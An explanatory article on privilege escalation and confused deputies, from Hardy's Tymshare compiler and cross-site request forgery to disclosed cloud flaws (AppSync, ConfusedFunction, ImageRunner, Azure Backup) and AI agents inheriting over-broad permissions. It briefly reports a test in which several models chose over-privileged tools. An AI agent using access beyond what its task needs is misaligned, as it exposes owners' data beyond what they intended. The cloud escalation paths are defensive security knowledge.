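# Privilege escalation when AI agent permissions are built on older access systems

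## How does a computer system decide what a program may do?

An access control system determines what each person or program may do on a computer or network, such as read a file, start a server or delete a customer's records. Engineers designed today's systems for employees, servers and applications, but in the past few years companies have begun adding AI agents to them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser or a database connection. The agent receives an identity and some permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) observes that the agent then works through the same controls as other users and programs. If those controls grant more access than their administrators intended, the agent gets the extra access too. Privilege escalation occurs when a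 person or program gains authority that the access policy was never meant to give.

Suppose a company runs an agent that sends customers download links, and each link needs a digital signature to prove it is genuine. An administrator gives the agent permission to sign data in the name of a Google Cloud account that the company's software already uses. According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, anyone who may sign arbitrary data for an account can also obtain access tokens for it, and those tokens give access to everything else the account may use. If the account can read the billing database, so can the agent, without any break-in or software fault. Google advises administrators to find out what such permissions enable before granting them.

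### Who is making the request, and may they?

Authentication establishes who is making a request, using a password, a cryptographic key or some other proof. Authorization separately determines whether that party, called a principal, may do what it requests. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore also as the unit of accountability. When something goes wrong, the log shows a principal's name. A principal can be a person, a server or an agent.

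An access control list is the simplest way to record who may do what. Each file has a list of the principals who may use it, usually with what each may do. For example, the payroll file's list might allow Ana to read and change the file but allow the backup program only to read it. Saltzer and Schroeder contrasted these lists with capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each principal holds for every object it may use.

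Lists become unmanageable once a company has thousands of employees and millions of files. Role-based access control, which *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) dates to the 1990s, assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. An administrator decides once what a payroll clerk may do and then gives each clerk that role. The word "role" now has two meanings, which confuses newcomers. On Google Cloud, a role is a bundle of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a role is an identity, and a principal that switches into it receives temporary credentials with the role's permissions (AWS, *Identity and Access Management*).

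Cloud platforms rent out computing and storage over the internet, and they gather all of this into a service for identity and access management, or IAM. Administrators write policies, which are short structured documents that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources, sometimes under conditions such as a date. AWS's *How IAM works* sets out the procedure. Each request arrives with its context: the action, the resource, the principal with its policies, and circumstances such as the time and the network address. The service refuses every request by default. A policy that explicitly allows the action overrides that refusal. An organisation can also set outer limits on what its policies may allow, and where such limits exist they must all permit the action as well. A single explicit denial defeats any number of allowances. (The account's root user, the owner's master login, is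 generally exempt from the default refusal.)

This procedure is strict and works well for its purpose, but it evaluates one request from one principal at a time. It has no step for predicting what the program that receives the request will do once the request is allowed.

### Service accounts and access tokens

When a program runs unattended, no one is there to enter a password, so the platform gives the program its own identity. Google calls this a service account, and Microsoft's equivalent is a service principal. An administrator typically attaches the account to the machine that runs the program. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, applications on that machine can then authenticate as the account and use whatever the account is allowed to use.

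A service account is a principal, because it holds permissions. It is also a resource, because other principals can hold permissions to edit it, attach it to another machine, or impersonate it. Impersonating an account means authenticating as it, which gives access to everything the account can access. The single entry "Ana may impersonate the report generator" therefore gives Ana the use of all the report generator's permissions, including any it acquires later. The signing permission in the download-link example is a permission of this kind.

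Some of these accounts are easy to overlook. Google creates and manages accounts called service agents so that its services can act on a customer's behalf. (They are unrelated to AI.) By default, Google Cloud hides them on the console page where administrators review permissions, even when they hold a role on the customer's project.

Once a program has proved its identity, it receives an access token, a digital credential that it presents with each request. The receiving service checks the token, identifies the principal from it, and proceeds to authorization. The token's scope restricts it to certain operations or services, so it usually gives access to only part of what its principal may use. Its audience is the service meant to accept it, according to Microsoft's *access tokens*. Under Microsoft's *access token claims reference*, a service must reject any token whose audience does not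 match. A service that skips this check can accept a token that someone obtained for use elsewhere.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Expiry is therefore an important protection, and Google Cloud's *Token types* shows how much it varies. A user's token lasts an hour, and the platform can revoke it sooner. A service account's token lasts an hour by default, or up to twelve if an administrator allows it, and nobody can revoke it before it expires. Google also issues tokens to agents that have their own identities. Such an agent can request a token bound to its certificate, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Binding does not stop an agent from misusing a token it holds legitimately.

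### Permission and authority

A permission is a right that the access system grants a principal directly. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro argued that a full list of a program's permissions does not fully describe what the program can do. They used the word *authority* for everything a program can bring about, directly or through other programs it may interact with.

A company's network has three programs. Program A is allowed to read one file and invoke program B. B may invoke program C, which may delete records from the customer database.

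| Program | Permissions on the list | Effects within reach through invocation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read one file; invoke B | Read the file; delete records |
| B | Invoke C | Delete records |
| C | Delete records | Delete records |

An auditor who searches the permissions for anyone able to delete records finds C and nobody else. Yet if B forwards whatever A sends, and C deletes whatever B specifies, A can delete any record in the database. Write P(X) for what program X may do directly to files and data, and I(X) for the programs it may invoke. The most that X can bring about by invoking others is then

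$$M(X) = P(X) \cup \bigcup_{Y \in I(X)} M(Y)$$

For A, this gives the right to read the file together with M(B), which equals M(C), which is the right to delete records. Information can travel along the same links as well. If A copies the text of its file into a message to B, then B has authority to read a file for which it has no permission. (Miller and Shapiro's own example is of this sort, with Alice passing the contents of a system file to Bob.)

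The formula gives an upper bound, and A's real authority may be well below it. If B forwards only requests about records more than seven years old, A can delete only those records. If B calls C on a fixed schedule and ignores what A sends, A can delete nothing. Miller and Shapiro distinguish bounds based only on the arrangement of permissions from tighter bounds that also take the programs' behaviour into account. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for several of these bounds. The tighter bound is useful only if someone can say how B will behave. With ordinary software, a reviewer can read the code. If B is an AI agent, a language model chooses each action based on the text it is given at the time, so the looser bound may be the only one an administrator can defend.

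Because authority depends on behaviour, it can also change while every permission stays the same. Alan Karp made this point in Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list thread about the words "permission" and "authority". If a programmer updates B so that it forwards everything, A gains the power to delete every record, even though the permission lists haven't changed. Karp's other example is a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds a company's home page, but the server sends that file to anyone who visits. A review of permissions alone would wrongly suggest that the file is a safe place to keep secrets.

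Useful services, including the web server, work by giving users authority beyond their permissions. A bank customer, for example, has no permission on the bank's ledger but can still move money through the bank's website. This becomes a problem when the authority exceeds what the policy's writers intended. One case is the confused deputy, a program that someone leads into using its own authority on behalf of a party who lacks it. Cloud platforms deliberately support chains of authority. In one that Google documents, service account A has no permission on account C but can obtain a token for it, because A holds a delegation permission on account B and B may create tokens for C.

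### Flaws, defaults and misconfigurations

Security researchers' disclosures often use the same vocabulary for any excess of authority, though quite different faults can lie behind it.

A software flaw can let a program do more than the platform's stated policy allows. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reported that a Microsoft role for managing agents was limited to one class of objects in the documentation, but the code let it reach another. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026. Such flaws expose even careful customers, and only the vendor can remove them.

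An over-broad default is a starting setting that grants too much access, even though the platform works exactly as documented. For example, Google Cloud creates default service accounts when a customer turns on certain Google services. Depending on the organisation's settings, it may automatically give these accounts the Editor role, which Google describes as highly permissive. In organisations created after 3 May 2024, a setting blocks the automatic grant unless someone changes it. Google strongly recommends that older organisations turn the grant off, but they have to do this themselves.

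A misconfiguration is a mistake the customer makes when setting up a system. For example, an administrator might attach an account that controls an entire project to a program that only needs to read one folder. A vendor patch cannot fix this, but the customer can correct it the same day.

The line between a default and a misconfiguration is the most open to dispute, because Google makes customers responsible for managing the default accounts it creates. A researcher can fairly call a broad grant the vendor's default, and the vendor can fairly reply that the customer should have changed it. The signing permission is harder to classify. It breaks no stated policy and nobody receives it by default, so by elimination the fault is the customer's. That seems a little harsh on an administrator who relied on the permission's name to understand what it allowed.

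Miller and Shapiro described another source of excess authority that fits none of these categories. A solitaire game on an ordinary computer only needs to draw in its own window and perhaps save a file, but it runs with all of the user's authority, so it could search her email and sell what it found. They argued that the operating system is working as specified and that its whole approach to access control is at fault. If most of agents' excess authority comes from this approach, patches and careful configuration will remove only part of it.

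### Least privilege when the program picks the plan

The solitaire game violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only what its task needs. Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether the principle is about permission or authority. The distinction matters in the toy network because program A has only two permissions, and may well need both, but can still empty the database.

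In practice, even conventional software has far more permissions than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's study of several clouds, in which identities used 1% of their permissions, and another study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, had more privilege than they needed. Some unused permissions are still necessary, such as those of a disaster-recovery account that may sit idle for years, but these can hardly explain gaps of this size.

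With agents, the task does not determine the permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from a set of records. It can produce the report by processing the records locally or by sending them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Wei and Xiong point out that permissions trimmed exactly to the hosted plan would still be excessive, because the local plan doesn't need the disclosure. An agent also composes its requests as it works. According to Wei and Xiong's history of the field, earlier designs, from the 1960s onward, were built on the assumption that trusted code fixed the set of requests in advance.

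Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a user who connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of token that has a broad scope. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (project store) that the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but not if the user then asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which means changing code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes over-provisioning to this flexibility in what agents can be asked to do, which tempts developers to grant broad sets of tools and credentials at the start. Developers also cannot rely on the agent to use only the access it needs. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of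 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have been enough.

Older controls also tend to be too coarse. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that a network rule can let an agent reach a payments service but does not control which payments it may make. The paper also warns against the common shortcut of letting an agent use an employee's credentials. If an agent uses Ana's credentials, the logs will record its actions as hers.

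## What is a confused deputy?

A confused deputy is a program that acts for other people and can end up using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Even a program with exactly the permissions it needs can do damage this way if an outsider chooses what it uses them on. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about lost billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed, and says it happened about eleven years earlier.

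### How a compiler overwrote the billing records

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file in its own system directory. They wrote that file's name into the compiler. Customers couldn't write to the directory, so the engineers gave the compiler its own permission to write to every file there.

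The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler tried to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

A compiler that a customer starts can use both the customer's permissions and its own. A problem arises only when the customer chooses a file and the compiler uses its own permission to open it.

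| File the compiler opens | Who chose the name | Whose permission should count | Whose permission opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics file | Tymshare's engineers | The compiler's | The compiler's |
| A customer's own file | The customer | The customer's | The customer's |
| Billing file | The customer | The customer's, so the request should fail | The compiler's |

The operating system checked only whether any of the compiler's permissions let it write to the file, and one of them covered the billing file. The request included the file name but not where the name had come from, so the system could not tell whether the customer or the engineers had chosen it.

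Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, because it was correct when written and became wrong only when the engineers gave the compiler its new permission. To notice the problem, somebody would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy considers several ways the compiler could have filtered out suspicious names and rejects them all. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler could not refuse those. It could not refuse the system directory either, because some people had legitimate access to it, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the engineers would have to change the compiler each time they added a sensitive file.

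### A formal definition, and what it leaves out

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines the problem formally. Let $(o,r)$ be the privilege of performing operation $o$ on resource $r$, and let $Priv(X)$ be the set of privileges that $X$ has. A deputy $D$ is confused if a request from a user $U$ causes it to perform some operation that its own privileges cover and the user's do not:

$$(o,r) \in Priv(D) \setminus Priv(U)$$

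In the Tymshare case, $U$ is the customer, $D$ is the compiler, and $(o,r)$ is writing to the billing file. The definition isn't specific to compilers, so $D$ could also be a cloud service or an AI agent.

Taken literally, though, the definition also covers cases where nothing has gone wrong. When a customer runs the compiler, it writes to the statistics file, which the compiler may write to but the customer may not. Gallo therefore adds two requirements. The first is that the request must itself pick out the target, which excludes the statistics file because the customer did not choose it. The second is that the requester must not be entitled to cause the action. A person can be entitled to cause an action without being entitled to perform it directly. For example, someone who pays through a payment gateway has no access to the banking system but is entitled to have the gateway move the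 money.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, instead define the attack by its outcome. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location an attacker might want to overwrite, either the attacker's actions make no difference to the location's final contents or the attacker could have written those contents directly. This definition is also too strict. In their version of the story, the compiler writes the bills, and a customer who submits a longer program legitimately changes the bill. They therefore let the programmer mark such code as deliberately acting on outside input, and they exempt it from the test.

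The definitions disagree about a deputy that always writes to the same database record but fills it with text from an outsider. Rajani and colleagues count this as an attack if the outsider could not have written to the record directly, and suggest it as a model of malicious input that reaches a database through a web server. Under Gallo's narrower definition, it is not a confused deputy because the outsider's request does not determine which record is written. The narrower definition fits Hardy's case better and identifies its cause, which is that the customer could name a file without having any right to it. But a security team that checked only for misused names would miss the database case.

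### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this cause ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a building whose doors open without a key for anyone entitled to enter. On Unix, for example, a program opening a file supplies the file's name but no credential. Most mainstream operating systems work similarly.

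This works for a program that acts for one person, but a program that acts for several cannot state which permission it is using, so its programmers cannot tie each permission to a purpose. The compiler's developers wanted it to write debugging output using the customer's permissions and statistics using its own, but Tymshare's system gave them no way to express that.

Access control lists also separate naming a resource from having the right to use it. Anyone can learn a file's name and pass it on. The name doesn't include the customer's rights, so when a program uses it, the operating system checks the program's permissions instead. Miller and colleagues trace the compiler's failure to this combination of one party's file name with another party's authority.

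Requiring programs to choose their credentials would help, but a program that tries each credential until one works is as easy to mislead as one that doesn't choose. The program has to keep track of what each credential is for. Hardy prefers capabilities, as do Miller and colleagues. A capability combines the name of a resource with the right to use it, so nobody can pass on one without the other.

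### Would the 1975 design principles have prevented it?

A couple of years before the events at Tymshare, Saltzer and Schroeder published eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Several apply to the case, though none would have resolved it alone.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, and Tymshare's system did check. But Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principle depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. At Tymshare the source was ambiguous, because the compiler made the request and the customer chose its target.

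Least privilege works better. The compiler needed to write to only one file but had permission for a whole directory, so limiting its permission to the statistics file would have saved the billing records. A customer could still have named the statistics file as the output file and overwritten it, though, and Hardy notes that any fix must protect that file too. Miller and colleagues describe a simplified version in which the compiler writes the bills itself, so it needs permission to write to the billing file, and the customer can still destroy the records. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't prevent the confusion.

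Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, which is a reason not to rely on lists of forbidden file names. They advised keeping mechanisms simple too, but Tymshare's rules for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down. Each clause that allowed more access opened holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not thrived.

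The 1975 paper comes closest to Hardy's problem in a brief remark about programs that call each other across a boundary between different sets of permissions. If the caller passes a value, such as a number, there is no special difficulty. If it passes a reference to something stored elsewhere, the designer must ensure that the called program can use that thing without violating its own protection. A file name is a reference of this kind. In 1973, the Honeywell 6180, which ran the Multics operating system, already handled a version of this problem with hardware that automatically validated the addresses callers passed as arguments.

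### Repairs that keep the access lists

The natural fix is for the compiler to check that a customer may write to the file they have named before it writes there. This would have saved the billing records. The check requires a reliable record of who the caller is, and programmers must include it before every use of a name supplied by a caller. If the compiler does the checking itself, the name may also come to refer to something else in the short time between the check and the opening of the file.

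Applying the check to every access blocks legitimate work. Customers aren't allowed to write to the statistics file, so the compiler could no longer write to it when they run it. *Stack Inspection*, a 2002 paper, describes the same difficulty in a mechanism that Java used. Under stack inspection, the system looks back through the chain of functions that led to a request and refuses it if any of them lacks the permission. In the paper's example, an applet (a small program, typically downloaded from a web page) calls a function that keeps a log file. The system stops the function from writing to its own log because the applet has no permission to use files. To write to the log, the function has to override the inspection, and it then relies on its own permission until the override ends. If the applet supplied the name of the file, the function can end up writing to a file that the applet has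 no permission to use, which is Hardy's problem again.

A deputy can instead adopt the caller's identity while it does the caller's work. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that in a system of access lists, a program changes its permissions by changing the principal identifier attached to it. A compiler running as the customer would be unable to open the billing file, even with no check in its own code, so there would be no gap between check and use. But it would also be unable to open the statistics file. Tymshare could have let every customer write to that file, but then any of them could have corrupted it. So the compiler has to switch identities back and forth, and missing a single switch brings the fault back. Customers are also at risk, because a program with a person's full identity can read or delete anything that person can. Hardy notes that Trojan horses, programs that secretly harm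 the people who run them, depend on this.

Some jobs cannot be split into a part that uses the deputy's permissions and a part that uses the caller's. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an instructor who wants each student to see their own grades and nobody else's. The student has no permission on the grade file, so a grade-keeping program that runs as the student cannot read it. If the program runs as itself, the operating system lets it read every grade in the class. Showing the right grades depends on both the program's permission and the student's identity, and only the program's own code combines them. A check that requires both parties to have permission also fails, because the student has none.

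Tymshare fixed this by adding a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. The compiler could then open the statistics file under its own permission and the debugging file under the customer's, so a customer's request to write to the billing file would fail. This works for the compiler if its programmers state the right authority every time. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the company also had permissions for things other than files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the idea, and the changes spread through the operating system.

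Longer chains of programs make the problem worse. If a customer asks a scheduling service to run the compiler overnight, the compiler's caller is the scheduling service, so a compiler that uses its caller's permission uses the service's instead of the customer's. *ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that access lists cannot give correct decisions when more than two principals take part, because the information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass between them.

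Gallo proves a related result. Let $\ell$ stand for the chain of events behind a request, and let $A(o,r,\ell)$ be the answer that an access check gives. An ordinary check ignores the chain, so

$$A(o,r,\ell) = A(o,r,\ell') \quad \text{for all } \ell, \ell'$$

The check must therefore give the same answer whether the compiler writes to the statistics file to keep its own records or because a customer named that file. So a system can't be safe from confused deputies if its checks ignore the cause of a request and its deputies have their own authority as well as their callers'. The proof is short and nearly restates its definitions, but the theorem is still a useful test of proposed repairs. A repair must either use some information about the origin of the request in the decision or have deputies give up their own authority. Gallo considers the second option impractical, and the grade-keeping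 program suggests why.

### Cross-site request forgery

Web browsers are confused deputies on a much larger scale. When a person logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, which is data that the browser stores and sends back with later requests. In *Cookies*, Bingler, West and Wilander (2024) explain that cookies let a server maintain a continuous session with a user, but acknowledge that cookies have many long-standing flaws that weaken security and privacy.

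Suppose Ana is logged in to her bank and opens a page on an unrelated site. That page can make her browser send the bank a request, such as one to transfer money. Browsers traditionally attached the bank's cookie to every request sent to the bank, no matter which site prompted it. The bank receives a valid login, confirms that Ana may move money out of her account, and makes the transfer. This attack is called cross-site request forgery.

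In Gallo's terms, the operator of the unrelated site is $U$, who has no right to Ana's money, and the browser is $D$. The cookie works as ambient authority. The other site only has to supply the bank's address and the details of the request, and the browser adds Ana's login. A stricter check of Ana's permissions would not help the bank, because she does have them. *ACLs Don't* attributes this attack to the loss of information between principals. It gives the same cause for clickjacking, in which a page tricks a visitor into clicking on something that belongs to another site.

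*Same-site Cookies* (West and Goodwin, 2016) proposed letting a server mark a cookie "SameSite", which tells browsers not to send it with requests that come from other sites. The forged transfer would then reach the bank without Ana's login, but so would a legitimate request from another site that relied on her being logged in. West and Goodwin claim only "some protection", and browsers still send the cookie with requests that begin on the site itself. The Samy worm exploited that kind of request on MySpace, a social network. It ran inside the site's own pages and used visitors' logins to post copies of itself.

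## How have confused deputies arisen in cloud platforms?

Cloud platforms depend on programs in the same position as Hardy's compiler. A company that wants nightly backups or a log archive usually relies on a service that the provider runs for all its customers. Each customer gives the service access to some of their resources, so it has authority in thousands of accounts and takes instructions from all their owners. It becomes a confused deputy if one customer can direct it at another customer's resources, or if an employee can use it to exercise permissions that only administrators were meant to have. Researchers have found both problems in the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The services described below are ordinary software, not AI agents.

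### Lending a role to an outside company

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains the cross-account case with a fictional company, Example Corp, that monitors customers' AWS accounts and helps them cut costs. To give Example Corp access, a customer creates a role with the necessary permissions and names Example Corp in the role's trust policy, which lists who may switch into the role. The customer then sends Example Corp the role's identifier, and Example Corp's software can switch into the role whenever it prepares a report.

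Suppose another Example Corp customer enters the first customer's role identifier instead of their own. These identifiers are not secret, since they consist mainly of an account number and a name. Example Corp's software requests the role, AWS grants the request because the trust policy lists Example Corp, and the second customer receives a report on the first customer's account. As at Tymshare, someone gained access by supplying a name to a program that had permission to use it.

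AWS's remedy is the external ID. Example Corp assigns a different ID to each customer, and the customer writes theirs into the role's trust policy. When Example Corp requests a role, it sends the ID of the customer it is working for. Let $e(c)$ be the ID that Example Corp assigned to customer $c$, and let $t(R)$ be the ID in the trust policy of role $R$. AWS lets Example Corp switch into $R$ while working for $c$ only if

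$$e(c) = t(R)$$

The second customer's ID does not match the one on the first customer's role, so the request fails. In Gallo's terms, the ID adds a little information about the request's origin to the access decision.

AWS cannot independently verify which customer prompted the request. It compares two values, and Example Corp supplies one of them, so the protection depends on Example Corp sending the right one. If Example Corp let customers choose their own IDs, a customer could copy someone else's ID along with their role identifier. AWS therefore tells vendors to generate the IDs themselves. It does not treat the ID as a secret, because a person who knows another customer's ID cannot exploit it without making Example Corp send it.

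The ID is also optional. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that a vendor will have access to other customers' accounts unless it runs a separate copy of its service for each customer. SANS considers the vendor ultimately responsible for preventing access between customers, though customers can make such access less likely.

Google Cloud customers have had to choose between two risky ways of giving outside companies access. *Wayward Sheriffs and Confused Deputies*, by Tenable, which sells security software, reports that these companies most commonly use service account keys, which are long-lived credentials that can leak. Customers can instead let the vendor impersonate a service account, which avoids handing over a key but is open to confused deputy attacks. Tenable proposed a third method and asked Google to adopt it.

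### When one service calls another

The deputy can also be one of the provider's own services. AWS uses the term "cross-service impersonation" for one service calling another. This can lead to a confused deputy problem if someone manipulates the calling service into acting on another customer's resources.

AWS uses CloudTrail, its service for recording activity in an account, as an example. A company with several accounts can have CloudTrail deliver all its logs to one storage bucket. The bucket's owner adds a policy that allows CloudTrail to write there, without restricting whose logs it may deliver. Because CloudTrail works for every AWS customer, a stranger who knows the bucket's name could set up CloudTrail in their own account to deliver logs to it as well. The only damage here is unwanted log files, but the same gap matters much more with a service that reads data.

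Bucket owners can address this with a source condition. When an AWS service makes a request on a customer's behalf, it can include the account and resource it is acting for, and the bucket's policy can require particular values. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* describes two such conditions. SourceAccount accepts requests made for any resource in a given account, and SourceArn can restrict them to a single resource. AWS says the most effective protection is SourceArn with the resource's full identifier. Owners who don't know the full identifier, or who need to cover several resources, can use wildcards, which let more requests through.

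A customer who uses an external ID relies on the vendor to report the origin of a request correctly, while a source condition relies on AWS's own service, which is probably safer. But somebody still has to write the condition. The company's logs will reach the bucket even if its policy lacks one, so the bucket's owner may never notice the omission.

### Roles in other customers' accounts

AppSync is an AWS service that gives apps access to data from several sources. A customer specifies a role for AppSync to use when it fetches the data, and that role's trust policy names AppSync. Since AppSync works for every customer, it has to stop customers from specifying roles that belong to someone else.

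*A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (Datadog Security Labs, 2022) reports that researchers at the monitoring company Datadog got past this protection. An attacker could then make AppSync switch into roles in other customers' accounts, if those roles trusted AppSync, and gain access to resources there. AWS (2022) attributed the failure to AppSync's handling of upper- and lower-case letters, which could let a request bypass its validation of roles in other accounts. Unlike Tymshare's compiler, AppSync had a check, but it was faulty.

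According to The Record's *Amazon addresses vulnerability affecting AWS AppSync*, Datadog's researchers found and reported the flaw on 1 September 2022, and AWS reproduced it the next day and had a fix in place by 6 September. AWS then examined logs since AppSync's launch and found that the only related activity was between accounts the researcher owned. This search mattered because customers could not rule out earlier attacks themselves.

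Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had a similar problem more recently. *Azure's Weakest Link* (Gulbrandsrud, 2026) describes five ways to misuse a shared service that holds customers' credentials for databases and business software. Each gave access to other customers' connections. The damage depends on what the stored credentials allow. Customers can limit them, but Gulbrandsrud guesses that few do.

### Attaching a role to a program

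Confused deputies can also arise within a single company's account, often because someone can choose which identity a program runs under. A cloud function is a small program that the platform runs on demand with the permissions of an attached role. Suppose Ana may not read the customer database, but she may create functions and attach any role to them. She can write a function, attach a role that has access to the database, and have the function read the records for her. In the notation of the toy network, for every role $R$ that Ana may attach to code she controls,

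$$P(R) \subseteq M(\text{Ana})$$

Ana can then do anything the role may do directly. She must control the code for this to work, because if a colleague had written the function and she could only attach the role, she would gain only what the function's existing behaviour allowed.

Cloud platforms therefore require a separate permission to attach an identity. AWS calls it PassRole, and Google requires permission to "act as" the service account. An administrator can use these permissions to let Ana attach only the role her functions need. But if Ana can attach any role, she may effectively be able to use every role the service can run under, even if the administrator thought of the permission as part of letting her deploy programs.

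This safeguard works when a person chooses the identity. Tenable found cases in Google Cloud in which one of Google's services attached it automatically.

### ConfusedFunction and ConfusedComposer

In July 2024, Tenable's *ConfusedFunction* described a flaw in Cloud Functions, Google's service for running small programs on demand. Creating or updating a function started a background process. One step of that process used Cloud Build, a separate service that assembles a program from its source code and the packages it relies on. The process attached Cloud Build's default service account to the build.

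The user who updated the function had some control over the code that ran during the build, including its packages. Google checked that the user had permission to update functions, but not that they had permission to use the build account. The user could therefore gain the build account's permissions, which included access to stored files, the source code of other functions, and the registries where a company keeps its software packages and containers. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability In Cloud Functions* rated the flaw as medium severity and identified Cloud Build as the confused deputy.

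Google responded by switching Cloud Build to the default service account of Compute Engine, its service for renting virtual machines, according to SC Media's *Significant compromise possible with novel Google Cloud vulnerability*. Tenable researcher Liv Matan explained in IT Section's *Vulnerabilidade ConfusedFunction afeta Google Cloud Platform segundo Tenable* (2024) that Google had left the privileges of older Cloud Build accounts unchanged so that existing systems would keep working. Those systems remained exposed, and Tenable urged their owners to act. Even for new functions, the improvement depends on the company's settings, because the Compute Engine account can automatically receive the broad Editor role.

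Cloud Composer, which schedules and runs data-processing jobs, had the same arrangement. Tenable's *ConfusedComposer* (2025) reported that a person with permission to edit a Composer environment could gain the permissions of the default Cloud Build account. When someone added a software package to the environment, Composer automatically started a build with that account attached. Google checked whether the person could edit the environment, but again did not check whether they could use the build account. Tenable describes the flaw as a variant of ConfusedFunction. Google has fixed it by having Composer install packages under the environment's own service account.

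In both cases Google changed the account that does the work, which limits the privileges a user can gain. But the build still isn't tied to the permissions of the person who started it, so that person may still gain privileges if the replacement account has any that they lack.

### ImageRunner and the "Jenga" problem

Tenable also published ImageRunner in April 2025, a few weeks before ConfusedComposer. It concerned Cloud Run, which runs programs packaged as container images. An image bundles a program with the other software it needs and may contain a company's private code or secrets. To start a program, Cloud Run fetches its image from the company's private store through a service agent, an account that Google manages.

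Someone with permission to update a Google Cloud Run service could have Cloud Run's service agent fetch a container image from a private store that they could not access themselves. Until January 2025, Google did not require the person deploying a program to have permission to read its image.

This fix is closer to the one Hardy's compiler needed. The service agent can still read many images, but it now fetches an image only for someone who has permission to read it. This is practical because developers can reasonably be given permission to read images. They have much less reason to hold a build account's permissions, which may explain why Google didn't use the same approach for Cloud Functions.

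Cloud providers build new services on top of existing ones, so a risky default in a lower service can affect everything above it. Tenable compares this to Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a wooden tower. Cloud Functions and Cloud Composer do different jobs, but both relied on Cloud Build and exposed its default account. Agent platforms such as Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's AgentCore are also built on their providers' existing identity systems.

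The Jenga comparison is useful but imperfect. A Jenga tower falls when someone removes the wrong block, but a cloud service with an over-privileged account underneath keeps working normally, so developers may have little reason to look at the lower service. Cloud Composer's flaw suggests that even the provider can miss a problem it has already dealt with elsewhere.

### The dispute over Azure Backup

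Security researcher Justin O'Leary published two disclosures in 2026 about services that connect a cloud platform to Kubernetes. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containerised programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. Kubernetes and the cloud platform each have their own users and permissions, so a service that works across both has to translate between the two systems.

O'Leary (2026), in *Microsoft Silently Patched a CVSS 9.9 Privilege Escalation in Azure Backup*, examined the service that backs up Kubernetes clusters on Azure. A feature called Trusted Access gives the backup software cluster-admin rights, which allow full control of the cluster. O'Leary reported that someone with only the Backup Contributor role in Azure, and no Kubernetes permissions, could enable backup for a cluster, and Azure would then grant Trusted Access automatically. That person could use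 backups and restores to access the cluster's secrets and run their own programs in it. Azure did not check whether the person enabling backup had the right to grant cluster-admin rights.

O'Leary reported the attack to Microsoft on 17 March 2026. Microsoft rejected the report on 13 April, saying the attacker "already held administrator access" to the cluster. O'Leary says this is factually incorrect because the attack grants administrator access and does not require it.

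He then took the case to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports. By his account, CERT/CC validated the finding on 16 April, gave it the tracking number VU#284781, and planned to publish it on 1 June. On 4 May, Microsoft recommended that MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, not assign the finding a CVE number. O'Leary says that Microsoft also described his report as "AI-generated content", which he believes does not address its technical claims. CERT/CC closed the case two days later, citing CVE rules that in effect give Microsoft the final decision on numbers for its own products.

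On 12 May, O'Leary announced that the attack no longer worked. Azure now returned an error he had not seen in March and required someone to set up Trusted Access manually before enabling backup. The identities used by the backup vault and the cluster also needed roles they had not needed in his earlier tests. He concluded that Microsoft had fixed the flaw without telling customers.

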